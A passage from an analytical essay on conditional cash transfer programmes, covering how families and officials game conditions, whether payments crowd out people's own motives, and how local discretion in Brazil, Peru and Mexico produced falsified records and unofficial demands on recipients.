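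Families can also follow a rule exactly and still defeat its purpose. The north Indian state of Haryana wanted parents to stop seeing daughters as a burden to marry off early. From 1994 to 1998, its programme Apni Beti Apna Dhan ("Our daughters, our wealth") gave poor and lower-caste families 500 rupees when a girl was born, plus a savings bond that would be worth 25,000 rupees when she turned 18 if she was still unmarried. Biswas and Das (2021), in *What's the worth of a promise?*, contrast this single promised sum with the frequent payments of most CCT programmes.

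The International Center for Research on Women evaluated the programme when the first girls reached 18. Girls Not Brides, a network that campaigns against child marriage, reports that the evaluators found no significant overall difference between girls in the programme and other girls. But once they had turned 18, the girls in the programme were 59 per cent more likely to be married. Ideas for India's *Do promises work?* also reports a rise in marriages at 18 and 19, and that families used the money as dowry.

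Haryana's bond paid out a large sum when a girl reached the legal age of marriage, and some parents treated it as a contribution towards the wedding. This broke no rules. Baird and colleagues had predicted something similar for unconditional money in Bangladesh. Marrying at 18 is better than marrying at 15, but it is hard to argue that the programme changed how these parents valued their daughters.

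Mexico's maths trial contained a similar loophole. A tenth-grader who scored at the second-lowest level and stayed there the next year would earn 2,500 pesos in total. The same student would earn 4,000 by failing on purpose in tenth grade and recovering in eleventh. The designers noticed this but kept the schedule because they wanted to stress progress and thought students would be too unsure of their own results to plan so far ahead.

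A randomised evaluation of Zambia's Child Grant from 2010 to 2014 found that unconditional payments to families with a child under five did not change overall fertility. Policymakers often worry that payments for children will lead poor families to have more of them, but raising a child costs far more than most grants pay, so having a baby for the money would make little sense.

### Acting on a rule that does not exist

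People respond to what they think the rule is, which may differ from the written rule. Morris and colleagues (2004), in *Conditional cash transfers are associated with a small reduction in the rate...*, studied a programme in north-east Brazil that paid poor families to use preventive health services. They compared 1,387 children under seven in the programme with 502 similar children whose families were due to join but did not. The children in the programme gained weight slightly more slowly.

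One possible reason is that some mothers mistakenly thought the money was for underweight children and would stop if the child grew well. Any mothers who believed this had a reason to fear the improvement the payment was meant to bring about. The evidence for this is thin because the families were not randomly assigned, the difference in weight was small, and nobody has shown that any mother deliberately fed a child less.

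Some people who appear to be gaming the conditions may have misunderstood them. In Bihar, only 56 per cent of the primary-school families surveyed knew the exact attendance rule, and in Morocco, most parents whose payments depended on attendance did not know about the condition. A programme with dozens of approved activities would give people many more rules to misunderstand.

### What makes gaming common or rare

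Suppose a programme pays *T* for a behaviour that costs a person *b* in time, effort or lost wages. A false record costs *f*, which covers the favour owed to whoever signs it, the risk of a penalty and the person's own dislike of lying. People will choose whichever of the two costs less, as long as it also costs less than *T*. The table shows what this means for 100 people if *b* varies evenly from 0 to 200 pesos and *f* is the same for everyone:

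| Cost of a false record | Payment | People who do the behaviour | People who get a false record | People on the official record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pesos | 40 pesos | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 60 pesos | 80 pesos | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 60 pesos | 160 pesos | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 150 pesos | 80 pesos | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 150 pesos | 160 pesos | 75 | 25 | 100 |

When the payment doubles from 40 to 80 pesos, recorded participation rises fivefold, but only ten more people change what they do. Once the payment exceeds the cost of a false record, raising it further achieves nothing, and making records harder to fake does more good. Real people differ in how much they mind lying and how easily they can find somebody to sign, so the change would be more gradual, as it was in the Mexican classrooms.

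As expected, cheating tended to rise with the payment. Mexican applicants hid more of their belongings when they stood to gain more, and students copied more once they knew the money was real. But in Uganda, a bonus worth almost a third of a month's pay did not increase false reports, perhaps because the teacher could not file a report alone.

A false record is easiest to get when the person who writes it also gains from it. Cilliers and colleagues note that head teachers across 21 African countries overstated enrolment far more once governments began to fund schools by the number of pupils. Environmental auditors understated pollution when the polluting firms were paying them. Some hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept patients off the official waiting lists to meet a 14-day target. The gain can also be political, as when a school principal owes the job to a mayor.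 An organisation that certifies volunteers might depend on income tied to the number it certifies. The Ugandan head teachers also had a stake in what they reported, but it included having a teacher in the classroom.

Gaming also depends on how much more effort the behaviour takes than faking the record of it. A vaccination takes a mother a morning, so she would save little time by forging the card. A pupil can copy test answers in minutes instead of spending months learning a year of maths. Most activities that people might be paid for after automation are closer to the maths test. Looking after a frail parent can take thirty hours a week, but a form stating that somebody has done so needs only one signature, often the parent's.

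## Does payment weaken people's own reasons for the behaviour?

Most people who truthfully report looking after a frail parent were doing so before anyone offered to pay them. The money may make it easier for them to carry on. It may also crowd out the reasons they already had, in which case the programme could reduce the amount of care.

### How a payment can backfire

Suppose a person's own motive for doing something is worth *v* to them, the good opinion it earns them is worth *s*, the payment is *T*, and the time and effort it takes are worth *c*. They do it if *v* + *s* + *T* is greater than *c*. The usual case for CCTs assumes that a payment changes only *T*. If the payment also lowers *v* or *s*, and the total loss is greater than *T*, it makes the behaviour less likely.

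Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* explains why *s* might fall. People differ in how kind and how greedy they are, and others judge them by what they do. An unpaid visit to a lonely neighbour is good evidence of kindness. Once the visit earns money, onlookers can't tell whether the visitor is kind or greedy, and she may begin to doubt her own motives too.

The table follows one woman who visits an elderly neighbour every Saturday at a cost to her of 50. The numbers are invented.

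| Situation | Own motive | Payment | Good opinion | Total | Does she visit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has ever paid her | 40 | 0 | 20 | 60 | Yes |
| A small payment | 25 | 15 | 5 | 45 | No |
| A larger payment | 25 | 40 | 5 | 70 | Yes |
| The payment ends, and only her good name recovers | 25 | 0 | 20 | 45 | No |

The larger payment would look like a success while it lasted, and the harm would appear only afterwards. A trial that stops measuring when the payments stop cannot detect that harm.

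Another family doesn't send its daughter to secondary school, because its own motive of 30 and the neighbours' good opinion, worth 5, fall short of the cost of 50. A grant of 25 gets her to school even if it lowers the family's own motive to 25. When the grant ends she drops out, but without it she would not have attended at all. Crowding out can lower attendance below its original level only among children who would have attended without payment. The experience of school may also raise the family's motive, and if it rises to 48, she will stay after the grant ends.

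The outcome therefore depends on how many people would comply without the money. In the earlier example of 100 children, 70 go to school without a grant and 78 go with one. Suppose that when the grant ends, one in ten of the original 70 has lost the motive to attend, and half of the extra eight keep attending out of habit. Attendance then settles at 67, three fewer than before the grant.

Bénabou and Tirole also distinguish acts people do for honour from acts they do to avoid stigma. Giving up a Saturday to help a neighbour brings honour because few people do it, and payment reduces that honour. Where nearly every family sends its children to school, keeping a child at home brings stigma. A grant that gets more children into school makes the remaining absentees stand out more, which could strengthen the social pressure to attend.

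### Blood donors, late parents and good deeds in public

The best-known claim about crowding out comes from *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors would reduce the amount and quality of blood because it would turn a gift into a sale. He mainly compared Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many were paid, so he could not rule out other differences between the two countries as the cause. Field trials since then have usually found that donors give more when blood banks offer gift cards or similar rewards, at least in the short run.

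Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Lateness increased, and it did not return to its earlier level when the centres dropped the fine. Wiegand (2019), in *Do early-ending conditional cash transfer programs crowd out school enrollment?*, gives the usual explanation that lateness had been a breach of an ethical norm, and the fine turned it into something parents could buy at a reasonable price.

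A CCT sanction could have a similar effect if a family treated a lost month's money as the price of a month's absence. Wiegand points out that, unlike the day-care fine, the price under Progresa was high enough for families to comply. But a family that has come to think of school as paid work has less reason to continue when the pay stops.

Ariely, Bracha and Meier, in *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, tested the part of the theory that concerns reputation. If payment weakens people's wish to be well thought of, it should do more damage to good deeds done in public, where others can see them, than to those done in private. In their experiments, this wish was an important motive, money weakened it, and payment was more likely to backfire for public acts.

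### Erasers for attendance in Ahmedabad

School grants pay for something that children may not enjoy and that their parents may choose for them, so results about blood donation and good deeds may not apply. *Unintended consequences of rewards for student attendance* (Visaria, Dehejia and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the few school trials that looked for crowding out after the reward ended. The trial followed 799 third-graders in 68 classes run by Gyan Shala, an organisation that offers free one-room classes in the slums of Ahmedabad, India.

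In randomly chosen classes, a supervisor told the children that missing lessons would make later ones harder to follow. The supervisor then promised two pencils and a brightly coloured animal-shaped eraser to every child who attended more than 85 per cent of the next 39 school days, and put up a wall chart showing each child's record. Researchers called the roll on six unannounced visits, three before the scheme, one during it and two afterwards.

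The erasers raised attendance by 7.4 percentage points during the scheme, but the average effect disappeared afterwards. Visaria and colleagues then separated the children who had been present at the first visit from the 203 who had been absent. Attendance among those who had been present returned to normal. Two months after the scheme ended, those who had been absent were 13.9 percentage points less likely to be in class than similar children who had never been offered a reward, and they scored 0.59 standard deviations lower in an independent test of maths and science.

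These figures are less reliable than they look. The 13.9 points measure a change since the autumn, before the reward existed. On the two autumn visits, 77 per cent of the previously absent children in the reward classes were present, compared with 66 per cent in the other classes. At the last visit the figures were 65 and 69 per cent. More than 10 of the 13.9 points therefore come from the reward classes losing an early lead that was probably due to chance. The test result comes from only 152 children. By Allan and Fryer's rule of thumb, the loss would equal over seven months of schooling, which is hard to believe when, by the researchers' estimate, the scheme caused these children to miss about eight days of school.

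If the result is real, discouragement explains it better than crowding out. Children who like school more have more of that liking to lose, yet the regular attenders lost nothing. Among the children who had been absent at the first visit, fewer than half reached the target in the reward classes, and the rest saw classmates collect erasers at a small ceremony. Visaria and colleagues found that later attendance fell by 16.8 points among those who missed the target and did not fall significantly among those who met it. Children in the low-attendance group also became more pessimistic about how well a child could do on a difficult sum. Progresa and Bolsa Família used the same 85 per cent threshold, so the children with the worst attendance were the most likely to miss it there too.

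Visaria and colleagues cite a study with the opposite result. Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy paid university students generously to go to a gym, and the students were still exercising more after the payments stopped.

### A scholarship for merit or for poverty

The reason people are given for a payment may matter as much as the money. In 2008 Cambodia's government began offering scholarships to fourth-graders in three provinces with high drop-out rates. In 51 schools, chosen at random, the scholarships went to the half of the class that scored highest in a test of maths and Khmer. In another 53 they went to the poorest half. Both scholarships paid 20 dollars a year for three years, about 3 per cent of what the average person there spent, and required pupils to stay enrolled, attend regularly and pass each grade. The remaining 105 schools started a year later, and their fourth-graders of 2008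 never received the money.

After three years, both the merit scholarship and the poverty scholarship had raised enrolment and attendance, but only the merit scholarship had raised test scores. Barrera-Osorio and Filmer (2016), in *Incentivizing Schooling for Learning*, think differences between the two groups of pupils are unlikely to explain this. They suggest that the way the scholarships were described might, since one group had been told they were clever and the other that they were poor.

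In *Long-Term Impacts of Alternative Approaches to Increase Schooling* (2019), Barrera-Osorio, de Barros and Filmer traced some of the pupils nine years after the programme began, when they were about 21 and had not been paid for more than five years. Recipients had 0.24 more years of schooling than the comparison group and were 8 percentage points more likely to have finished primary school. Those with merit scholarships scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on tests of thinking skills, and the gain was largest, at 0.23, among poor pupils. The poverty scholarship produced no clear gain in scores. Recipients also rated their health and quality of life higher, mainly because of the merit group, but they earned no more than the comparison group.

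The merit label may have strengthened the pupils' own reasons for working at school, but the study provides only indirect evidence of this. Barrera-Osorio and colleagues found no effect on personality traits or emotional difficulties, and their measures of perseverance and of belief in one's ability to improve were too unreliable to use. Still, neither label appears to have done lasting harm to schooling. In Morocco, parents came to value education more after a small payment with a clear message.

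Researchers studying CCTs rarely ask children or parents why they do what the programme pays for, and even less often ask again after the payments stop.

### Cooperation among recipients

A payment might also weaken the habit of helping others. The Center for Global Development's *Can Conditional Cash Transfers Boost Trust within Communities?* reports that trust within communities rose in a pilot in Tanzania, although policymakers had worried that state money would erode the informal help that families give one another.

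A study in Cartagena, Colombia, found a similar result. In 2007 researchers invited 1,451 people from two neighbouring districts to play a public goods game, in which each player gains by contributing less but the group gains most when everybody contributes. Pozón had been in the country's CCT programme, Familias en Acción, for more than two years, and Ciénaga had not yet joined. Players from Pozón cooperated considerably more. By 2008 the programme had reached Ciénaga, and cooperation there had risen to Pozón's level. Because the study covered only two districts, some other local event could have caused the rise, but its timing fits the programme.

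In *Coordination as an Unintended Benefit*, Polania Reyes had 714 Colombian recipients play a game in which everybody's earnings depend on whoever tries least, so effort pays only if the others make it too. Those enrolled for more than a year were more likely to choose the highest effort, and they earned more. This is probably because the programme brought recipients into regular contact, so they knew what to expect of each other.

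These games measure how recipients treat their neighbours, and parents could become more cooperative while caring less about school. A closer test of paid public service comes from rural Mexico, where the government pays communities to protect their land. Communities whose applications narrowly succeeded did about 50 per cent more patrolling, firebreak-building, pest control and soil conservation than those whose applications narrowly failed. People were already doing some of this work without pay, and the paid communities did no less unpaid work on the land or for the community than the others.

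The studies give stronger evidence of crowding out for acts that people already value, such as giving and helping, than for schooling. Even for those acts the evidence is mixed, since blood donors and Mexican land users mostly did more when paid, as ordinary economics would predict. Small payments for kind acts that others can see are the most likely to backfire.

### When Progresa's grants stopped at ninth grade

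If a grant has replaced a family's own reasons for schooling, enrolment should fall further when the grant ends than if there had never been a grant. Progresa's early rules allow a test because, for its first few years, the programme paid nothing after ninth grade. A teenager who finished junior secondary school in 2000 therefore lost the grant before high school. Wiegand compared poor pupils in villages that had received grants since 1998 with those in villages that joined at the end of 1999. Among pupils who had finished junior secondary school, those from the early villages were 10 to 14 percentage points less likely to go on to high school.

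Choosing the villages at random does not make this comparison fair, because the grants kept some pupils in school who would otherwise have left, and those pupils may have been unlikely to continue anyway. Wiegand used machine-learning methods to adjust for many characteristics recorded before the programme began, but the adjustment cannot account for anything the surveys missed, and the main sample has only 506 pupils. Reassuringly, parents' ratings of their children's abilities in early 1998 were at least as high for the graduates in the early villages as for the others.

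Several explanations besides crowding out would fit:

- Families may have felt the end of the grant as a loss, and people tend to mind a loss more than they would welcome a gain of the same size.
- They may have concluded that the government did not think high school worthwhile for poor children.
- The grants brought more struggling pupils into the classroom, which may have put some of the others off.

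Wiegand found little support for weaker classmates or the loss of money as the cause. The parents' ratings are evidence against weaker classmates. If the loss of money had been the main problem, more families in the early villages should have given lack of money, or the need for a child's work, as the reason for stopping school, but they did not. Other reasons, such as the pupil not liking school or the school being too far away, were 7 to 11 points more common. Wiegand concludes that a change in motivation or social norms is more likely, but says that the data are not enough to settle the question.

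None of these accounts easily explains why children from better-off families in the same villages, who could not receive the grants, became more likely to finish high school. Wiegand suggests that they wanted to set themselves apart from the poorer pupils who had joined their classes, or that seeing others get paid made them keener to prove themselves.

This is the best evidence that a CCT has crowded out schooling, and it concerns only entry into high school. Later surveys showed that children in the early villages still gained a few months of schooling overall from the programme.

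### When Mexico ended Prospera

The government later extended the grants to high school, and for almost two decades poor teenagers could count on them until they finished. When it abolished Prospera in 2019, Marquez-Padilla and colleagues could see whether the habit of attending school lasted without the grants. They used a quarterly labour survey to compare places where many households had received Prospera with places in the same state where few had, leaving out cities of more than 100,000 people. Enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel since 2014 but diverged in the autumn of 2019, after the summer break, when most dropping out happens.

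In a place where every household had been in the programme, enrolment among 15- to 17-year-olds fell by an estimated 8.9 percentage points. Boys' enrolment fell by 12.3 points, from an average of 73 per cent, and their employment rose by about 8 points, so more than half of the boys who left school because of the cut went to work. The estimate for boys held up in every alternative calculation. Girls' enrolment fell by 5.4 points, which could be due to chance. Among younger children the effects were small or did not hold up in the checks.

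So more than twenty years of payments had not led these boys' families to keep sending them to high school once they ended. This does not prove crowding out, because the boys lost a reason to attend at the same time as their families lost income, and the replacement grant sent far less money to the poorest places. To show that motivation had fallen, researchers would need to know how many boys would have been in high school if the programme had never existed, and no comparable group of villages went without it for those two decades.

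The fall was larger than the gain that Schultz found for boys when Progresa began, but this does not necessarily mean that the programme had weakened families' own motives. Schultz's gain came at the start of junior secondary school. By 2019 more than nine in ten children of that age were in school, and families were instead deciding at high school whether to keep a child in school.

Marquez-Padilla and colleagues suggest that Progresa may have permanently changed attitudes to educating girls, which would help explain why girls responded less when it ended. Girls' enrolment was behind boys' when Progresa started and overtook it during the programme. But many other things changed in Mexico in those years, and the study did not measure attitudes directly.

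COVID-19 closed Mexican schools in March 2020, so the evidence covers only one summer of dropping out. Some of the boys who left in 2019 may have gone back later.

### When the money ran out in Malawi

The Malawian experiment paid some schoolgirls only if they attended school and others unconditionally. It also included a smaller group of girls who had already left school. In the areas the researchers had chosen for the programme, every eligible girl in this group received conditional payments. *When the Money Runs Out* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2019) reports follow-up interviews with the participants in 2012, more than two years after the last payment.

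The girls who had been out of school kept much of what they had gained. They had completed 0.6 more years of school than similar girls without payments, and they had 0.15 fewer children each, a reduction of more than 10 per cent. They also said that they wanted fewer children. The table shows the difference that the payments made, in percentage points:

| Girls who had left school before the programme | Just after the payments ended | More than two years later |
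|---|---|---|
| Had a primary-school certificate | +5.8 | +8.1 |
| Had ever married | −15.7 | −10.7 |
| Had ever been pregnant | −8.1 | −4.0 |

But Baird and colleagues found no gains for them in earnings, household spending, health or control over their own lives, in a district where few adults of either sex have a formal job.

The unconditional payments had delayed marriage and pregnancy among girls who were in school at the start. Marriages and births rose sharply as soon as the money stopped, and by 2012 these girls were as likely to have married and had children as girls who had received nothing. A fall in HIV infections also disappeared. Recipients who married had still done so about half a year later than the unpaid girls, and children born to recipients during the programme seemed to be taller for their age, though Baird and colleagues treat the height result as exploratory.

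Schoolgirls who received conditional payments had no lasting gain either, largely because 88 per cent of the unpaid girls had finished primary school anyway. If two years of payment had weakened the paid girls' own reasons for schooling, they should have finished with fewer years of education than the unpaid girls, and there is no sign that they did. Like the Cambodian follow-up, this counts against crowding out in schooling.

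*Sustaining Impacts When Transfers End* describes two possible outcomes when a transfer stops. Households may go back to their old behaviour, or they may continue the new behaviour because the programme changed their norms and beliefs enough. In Malawi, the girls who returned to school kept the schooling and any certificates they had gained, whether or not their norms had changed. By contrast, the unconditional payments to schoolgirls had relieved a shortage of money, which came back when the payments stopped.

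When people are paid to look after a parent or run a youth club, the work has to be done again every week, so nothing accumulates in this way. If the payment stops, the work continues only if people still have their own reasons for doing it.

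## Who decides what counts as compliance, and how is that power used?

The payments in Malawi and Mexico stopped because a trial finished or a government closed a programme. While a programme is running, a family loses money when someone decides that it failed the condition. The written rule seldom settles this alone. Someone has to interpret it, record what the family did, judge whether there was a good excuse and apply the sanction, and each step leaves room for administrative discretion.

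### From the written rule to the local office

Juntos, Peru's conditional cash transfer programme, officially requires mothers to obtain identity documents for their children, send them to school at least 85 per cent of the time and take them to growth check-ups, according to Exemplars in Global Health's *Stunting reduction in Peru*. Pregnant women and new mothers must also attend their own check-ups. In return, the family gets 200 soles, about 60 dollars, every two months.

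A "local manager" employed by Juntos travels around the schools and clinics to check compliance. Cookson followed several of them in the Cajamarca region. In one district two managers shared 1,710 households, and in another two shared 1,004. Health workers were supposed to fill in the compliance forms. In 2012 they did so at 88 per cent of health facilities in the Cusco region but at none in Cajamarca. The managers there searched through the paper files themselves, although most had no medical training. When a file was missing or illegible, the manager decided whether to record the mother as compliant.

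Checking school attendance could be just as rough. When one school's administrator refused to help, a manager sat in the courtyard, called out names and asked the pupils whether each child still attended. Several times Cookson saw a manager write "no" before the child came running to correct it. The head office in Lima set a deadline for entering the data, and a mother whose details were not in the system by then lost her payment. To meet the deadline, some managers typed up the forms in internet cafés at their own expense.

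Bolsa Família leaves less to any one person, but it has the same gaps:

| Decision | Bolsa Família | Juntos in Cajamarca |
|---|---|---|
| What the condition is | National rules | National rules, plus whatever the local manager tells mothers |
| What the family did | Teachers and school directors | The local manager, from registers, medical files or other children |
| Whether there was an excuse | The school director | The local manager, informally |
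| What the family loses | A fixed series of sanctions, though the municipality can readmit an expelled family early | The next payment, if the manager's form shows a failure |

### Brazilian mayors and the attendance register

A Brazilian mayor cannot cancel a Bolsa Família sanction but may have influence over the schools that report attendance. Whether the mayor wants to use that influence depends on how voters react to enforcement. Brollo and colleagues tested voters' reaction first, using a coincidence of timing.

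The second round of the 2008 mayoral elections was on 26 October. Families learn of any penalty on the day they collect their payment, which depends on the last digit of an identification number. That month, families whose number ended in 1 to 5 were due to collect in the week before the vote, and the rest in the week after. The penalties were for absences in April and May, so only chance decided which of the penalised families found out before voting.

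Suppose two neighbourhoods in the same city each have 100 recipient families, and 11 in each are due a warning, which was about the average. In one, eight of the 11 happen to have low last digits, and in the other only three do. The families behaved the same way, so if the president's allies regularly do worse in places like the first neighbourhood, the early warnings are the likely reason.

When the share of families warned before the vote was one standard deviation higher, the candidate from President Lula's coalition received about one percentage point less of the vote, against an average of 49 per cent. The effect was larger for penalties that cost the family money. Warnings delivered in November, after the election, made no difference. Sitting mayors from other parties did not lose votes, so voters seem to have blamed the national government.

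The comparison covers only large cities, because smaller municipalities have no second round. Thirty cities held one, 18 of them with a coalition candidate. Brollo and colleagues also had to assume that recipients vote in the postcode where they live. In the few states where they could check, about three-quarters of recipients did. The design mostly captures the reactions of recipients and the people they talk to. A taxpayer who approves of strict rules would hardly notice whether a neighbour's warning arrived on the 20th or the 30th, so the study does not measure how much support the programme gains overall from being strict.

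In their other design, Brollo and colleagues test whether mayors respond to this risk. Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row, so first-term mayors have a reason to worry about the next election that second-term mayors lack. Towns that re-elect their mayors may also be better run, which would distort a simple comparison of the two groups, so the study looks at towns where the sitting mayor stood again and the result was very close. In these towns, the winner could run at the next election only if the sitting mayor had lost. Towns where the sitting mayor narrowly won were similar in population, income, urbanisation and public services to those where the mayor narrowly lost.

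In election years, enforcement was weaker under mayors from the president's coalition who could run again. The share of recipient families who received a warning was 0.6 percentage points, or about a fifth, lower than under coalition mayors who could not run. There was no such gap among mayors from other parties, who had nothing to fear from the penalties, and none in the year before an election. The number of families in the programme did not change, so mayors do not seem to have handed out extra places.

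Somebody could have protected families by reporting absent children as present, excusing more absences, or failing to send penalties that were due. The records suggest false attendance reports. Under first-term coalition mayors, the share of recipient pupils reported below the 85 per cent attendance threshold was about one percentage point lower, a drop of more than a quarter from the usual level. Once a child was recorded as absent too often, schools were no more likely under these mayors to excuse the absences, and the ministry in Brasília was no less likely to send the penalty. Falsely marking a child present may have been safer, since an excused absence still counts as an absence in the figures.

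The gap was concentrated in towns where many recipients attended schools with politically appointed principals. Some Brazilian principals win their posts through exams or a vote of the school community. In the average municipality studied, politicians directly choose about 12 per cent of principals, who may then owe their jobs to the mayor.

The misreporting is an inference, because nobody counted the pupils in these classrooms. Attendance might really have improved under first-term mayors, but that would not easily explain why recorded attendance rose only in election years, only under the president's allies and mainly where politicians had picked the principals. Drop-out rates, class sizes and school facilities were also similar on both sides of the line. The inference is strong, but attendance data begin in 2008, so the researchers could check the records for only one year without an election,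 2011.

The numbers are small, and most families faced the usual rules. But two families whose children had missed the same number of days could be treated differently because one lived in a town whose mayor could run for re-election. In *Protecting Conditional Cash Transfers*, Brollo (2018) suggests more audits around elections and moving decisions to officials who depend less on politicians. Brollo says nobody yet knows whether either would work.

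Elections can also make a programme better. Alain de Janvry, Frederico Finan and Elisabeth Sadoulet found that Bolsa Escola, the predecessor of Bolsa Família, reduced drop-out more in towns where the mayor could be re-elected. Those mayors had, for instance, registered families more openly or set up local councils. The government hardly enforced attendance under Bolsa Escola, so mayors could win votes by running the scheme well without angering many families. The two studies are compatible if voters support mayors who visibly run a scheme well but turn against them when their own families are penalised.

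### Extra demands in Peru

The Brazilian principals adjusted compliance records under a rule that everybody knew, whereas local managers in Cajamarca changed what mothers believed the rule to be. Cookson attended a meeting to which a Juntos manager had summoned about 80 mothers on behalf of Cuna Más, a separate state day-care programme that was short of children. The manager falsely told them that Juntos recipients had to leave their under-threes at the day-care centre, and the day-care worker warned that if they refused, the ministry might take away Juntos as well. Afterwards, half the women in Cookson's discussion groups said they had cried when they left their children there, while the other half were glad of the free time and the food.

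This was one of many shadow conditions. Women told Cookson that they had to do some of the following:

- march in parades, including political ones
- cook for the school lunch programme
- build a latrine and keep soap and toothbrushes in order
- plant a vegetable garden
- paint the Juntos flag on the house
- give birth in a health facility
- help to pay for treating a neighbour's broken leg

Every woman Cookson interviewed named at least two extra tasks, and the average was four or five. None could state the official conditions correctly, so they could not tell which tasks they were free to refuse. They also knew that the manager filled in the form that decided whether they would be paid, so the threat of losing the money worked whether or not anyone carried it out. The managers' supervisor said that if a manager told the mothers to come down the hill at ten at night, they would all come.

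Some demands were pointless, such as managers insisting on gardens in villages with too little water to irrigate them. The demand to give birth in a clinic could be dangerous. Giving birth with trained staff is safer if the clinic is open and a woman can reach it, but many women lived hours away on foot and clinics were often closed. Cookson was with a manager when they heard that a woman in a distant village was in labour. The district's only ambulance had not worked for a year, and two municipal officials decided that she would have to walk for more than an hour. At a meeting in the same district, a nurse told mothers that clinic births were advisable but not compulsory, and a manager immediately replied that Juntos would suspend women who gave birth at home. Mothers also reported having to pay a fine before health staff would issue birth certificates after home births.

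Cookson attributes these demands mainly to the managers' working conditions. They had contracts of three or six months, often worked 12 to 15 hours a day, and needed favours from the people whose records they had to check. Clinics gave them files and a place to sleep, and a local governor lent one of them a motorbike. In return, these people wanted the mothers' labour. A school director once complained to a manager that mothers would neither cook for the lunch programme nor pay towards a cook. The manager had earlier told the women that only school and health visits counted. But Juntos now required managers to prove they were at work by having a local official sign a form, and this manager needed the director's signature. She let him announce that the mothers must cooperate, and he signed.

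Managers did refuse some requests, such as teachers' appeals for money for school parties, but they believed in some of the tasks. In *The unseen gender impact of conditionality*, Cookson lists these beliefs among the causes, along with the lack of any workable way to complain. Juntos had a telephone line and an online form, but many recipients could not read and few had internet access. The security guard at the regional office turned away some women who travelled there. Programme evaluations did not help either, because they did not normally measure how the women spent their time.

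Officials in Lima already knew about the extra tasks when Cookson raised them. Some thought them unfair, but they blamed the enthusiasm of individual managers. One senior official called the activities great initiatives but said they had never been part of the programme and took mothers away from its real purpose. However, when Juntos was new, head office had endorsed similar activities as a complement to the payments. It stopped only after a new social ministry took over the programme.

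Exemplars in Global Health also reports unofficial conditions, including clinic births, clean stoves and leafy vegetables, and says they were particularly common before 2011, when the ministry took tighter control. Cookson still found them in 2013. National control may have made them rarer but did not end them, and the new requirement for signatures, meant to stop managers skipping work, gave local officials another favour to trade. Cookson worked closely in two districts of one region, so the study explains well how shadow conditions arise but doesn't show how common they were across Peru.

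### Clinic staff in Mexico

Something similar happened in Mexico, though clinic staff did the checking there instead of a travelling manager. Dygert's *Mexico's Antipoverty Program Oportunidades and the Shifting Dynamics of Citizenship* describes 18 months in 2003 and 2004 in a Mixtec-speaking village of about 1,200 people in Oaxaca. Three-quarters of its households received Oportunidades, as Progresa was then called. A doctor and three local women ran the clinic, gave the monthly health talks and certified attendance. A woman with three recorded absences could lose her payment.

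The clinic staff also added their own conditions, including a monthly clean-up of the village. Women mostly complied, but they complained that the demands took time from earning money. The basic payment was only about 30 dollars every two months, and the women also supported their children by weaving palm hats, raising animals or selling vegetables at market. Staff tended to see this trading as selfish. They also complained that recipients spent the grant on beer, although one of the health aides owned a shop that had some of its best sales, including beer sales, on the day the grants arrived.

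When Dygert told a regional supervisor in 2012 that staff had been adding conditions, he asked whether she approved of giving people something for nothing, and did not call the practice a mistake. His answer differs from the official line in Lima. It also shows how the political case for conditions can spread beyond the listed behaviour, since local officials can use the idea that recipients owe something in return to justify further demands.

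Elsewhere in Mexico, recipients picked up rubbish, cleaned schools and looked after gardens. Officials described the work as voluntary, but women told researchers that it was undignified and kept them from paid jobs. It also caused friction in villages with their own tradition of unpaid communal work, which village authorities organised and men mostly did. The women who coordinated the programme locally were now calling on the same free labour.

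Dygert's evidence comes from one village, but Dygert and Cookson found the same arrangement in different countries, nearly a decade apart. The people who could put a payment at risk also had other jobs to get done, and recipients had no reliable way to find out the rules.

### When the condition is good conduct

Keeping a tidy house was a shadow condition in Peru, where Juntos managers could only pretend they had the power to require it. In Hungary, the national government gave local councils that legal power in the early 2010s, allowing them to require people on working-age social assistance to keep their homes and yards in order, and a number of councils did.

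A requirement to keep a tidy yard gives officials more discretion than an attendance rule does. A family accused of missing too much school can ask to see the register and dispute particular days. Tidiness is a matter of opinion, and the yard may have changed by the time of an appeal. An inspector who dislikes a family can easily find fault with its yard. People who are poor, ill or living in a house that is falling down will also find the standard harder to meet, so those most likely to lose the benefit are often those who need it most.

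China's main income support for the poor, the minimum livelihood guarantee or *dibao*, officially depends on low income rather than good behaviour, but neighbourhood and village officials have a large say in who receives it. The political scientist Jennifer Pan argues in *Welfare for Autocrats* that the authorities have used this influence to keep political order, by steering the benefit towards people they regard as potential threats, such as former prisoners. The benefit brings regular contact with officials, who can then keep watch on the recipient. The payment can work as a means of control even if nobody fails a condition, because people who depend on an official's goodwill have reason to avoid offending that official.

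Some Chinese villages also run points schemes. Residents earn points for things such as keeping the yard clean, volunteering or treating elderly parents well, and can exchange them for goods, typically everyday household items. These schemes are more like the forum writer's credits for personal growth than any CCT is, but the prizes are small and nobody lives on them. Village officials or a committee of residents usually award the points, so neighbours judge each other's family life. A resident can shrug off losing a bottle of washing-up liquid because the committee thinks badly of them, but could not shrug off losing the money for their rent.

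### Discretion in the family's favour

A rule that left nobody any discretion would also do harm. If a Brazilian school director could not excuse absences for illness, a family would lose money because a child had a fever. A municipality that can readmit an expelled family before the usual 18 months can help if the family's circumstances suddenly worsen. In Cajamarca, a mother named Sunilda missed her daughter's last check-up because the nurse had told her not to bother coming. The official record had no space for that explanation, but the local manager believed her and gave her only a warning.

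Mexico wrote some of this leniency into the rules. The Mexican government's *ROP PROSPERA 2018*, the programme's operating rules for its last full year, put families into one of two schemes. Families had to meet the usual conditions where schools and clinics had room for them, and received the food payment without conditions where they did not. This meant a mother could not lose money because the clinic was full, and she did not have to rely on anybody's sympathy. However, families in the unconditional scheme did not get the school grants, so children with the worst services also received the least help to stay in education.

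Informal favours are easy to grant, but recipients cannot count on them. On one visit, a Juntos family asked a manager to overlook that their 17-year-old son had left school to work elsewhere, and gave her bags of freshly picked corn. She agreed to look into it. Later that day she scolded another recipient because neighbours had said the woman was disrespectful to her elderly mother, although this was unrelated to the programme's conditions. Teachers in Mumbai who overstated attendance more for some groups of children than for others were similarly generous but uneven in using their discretion.

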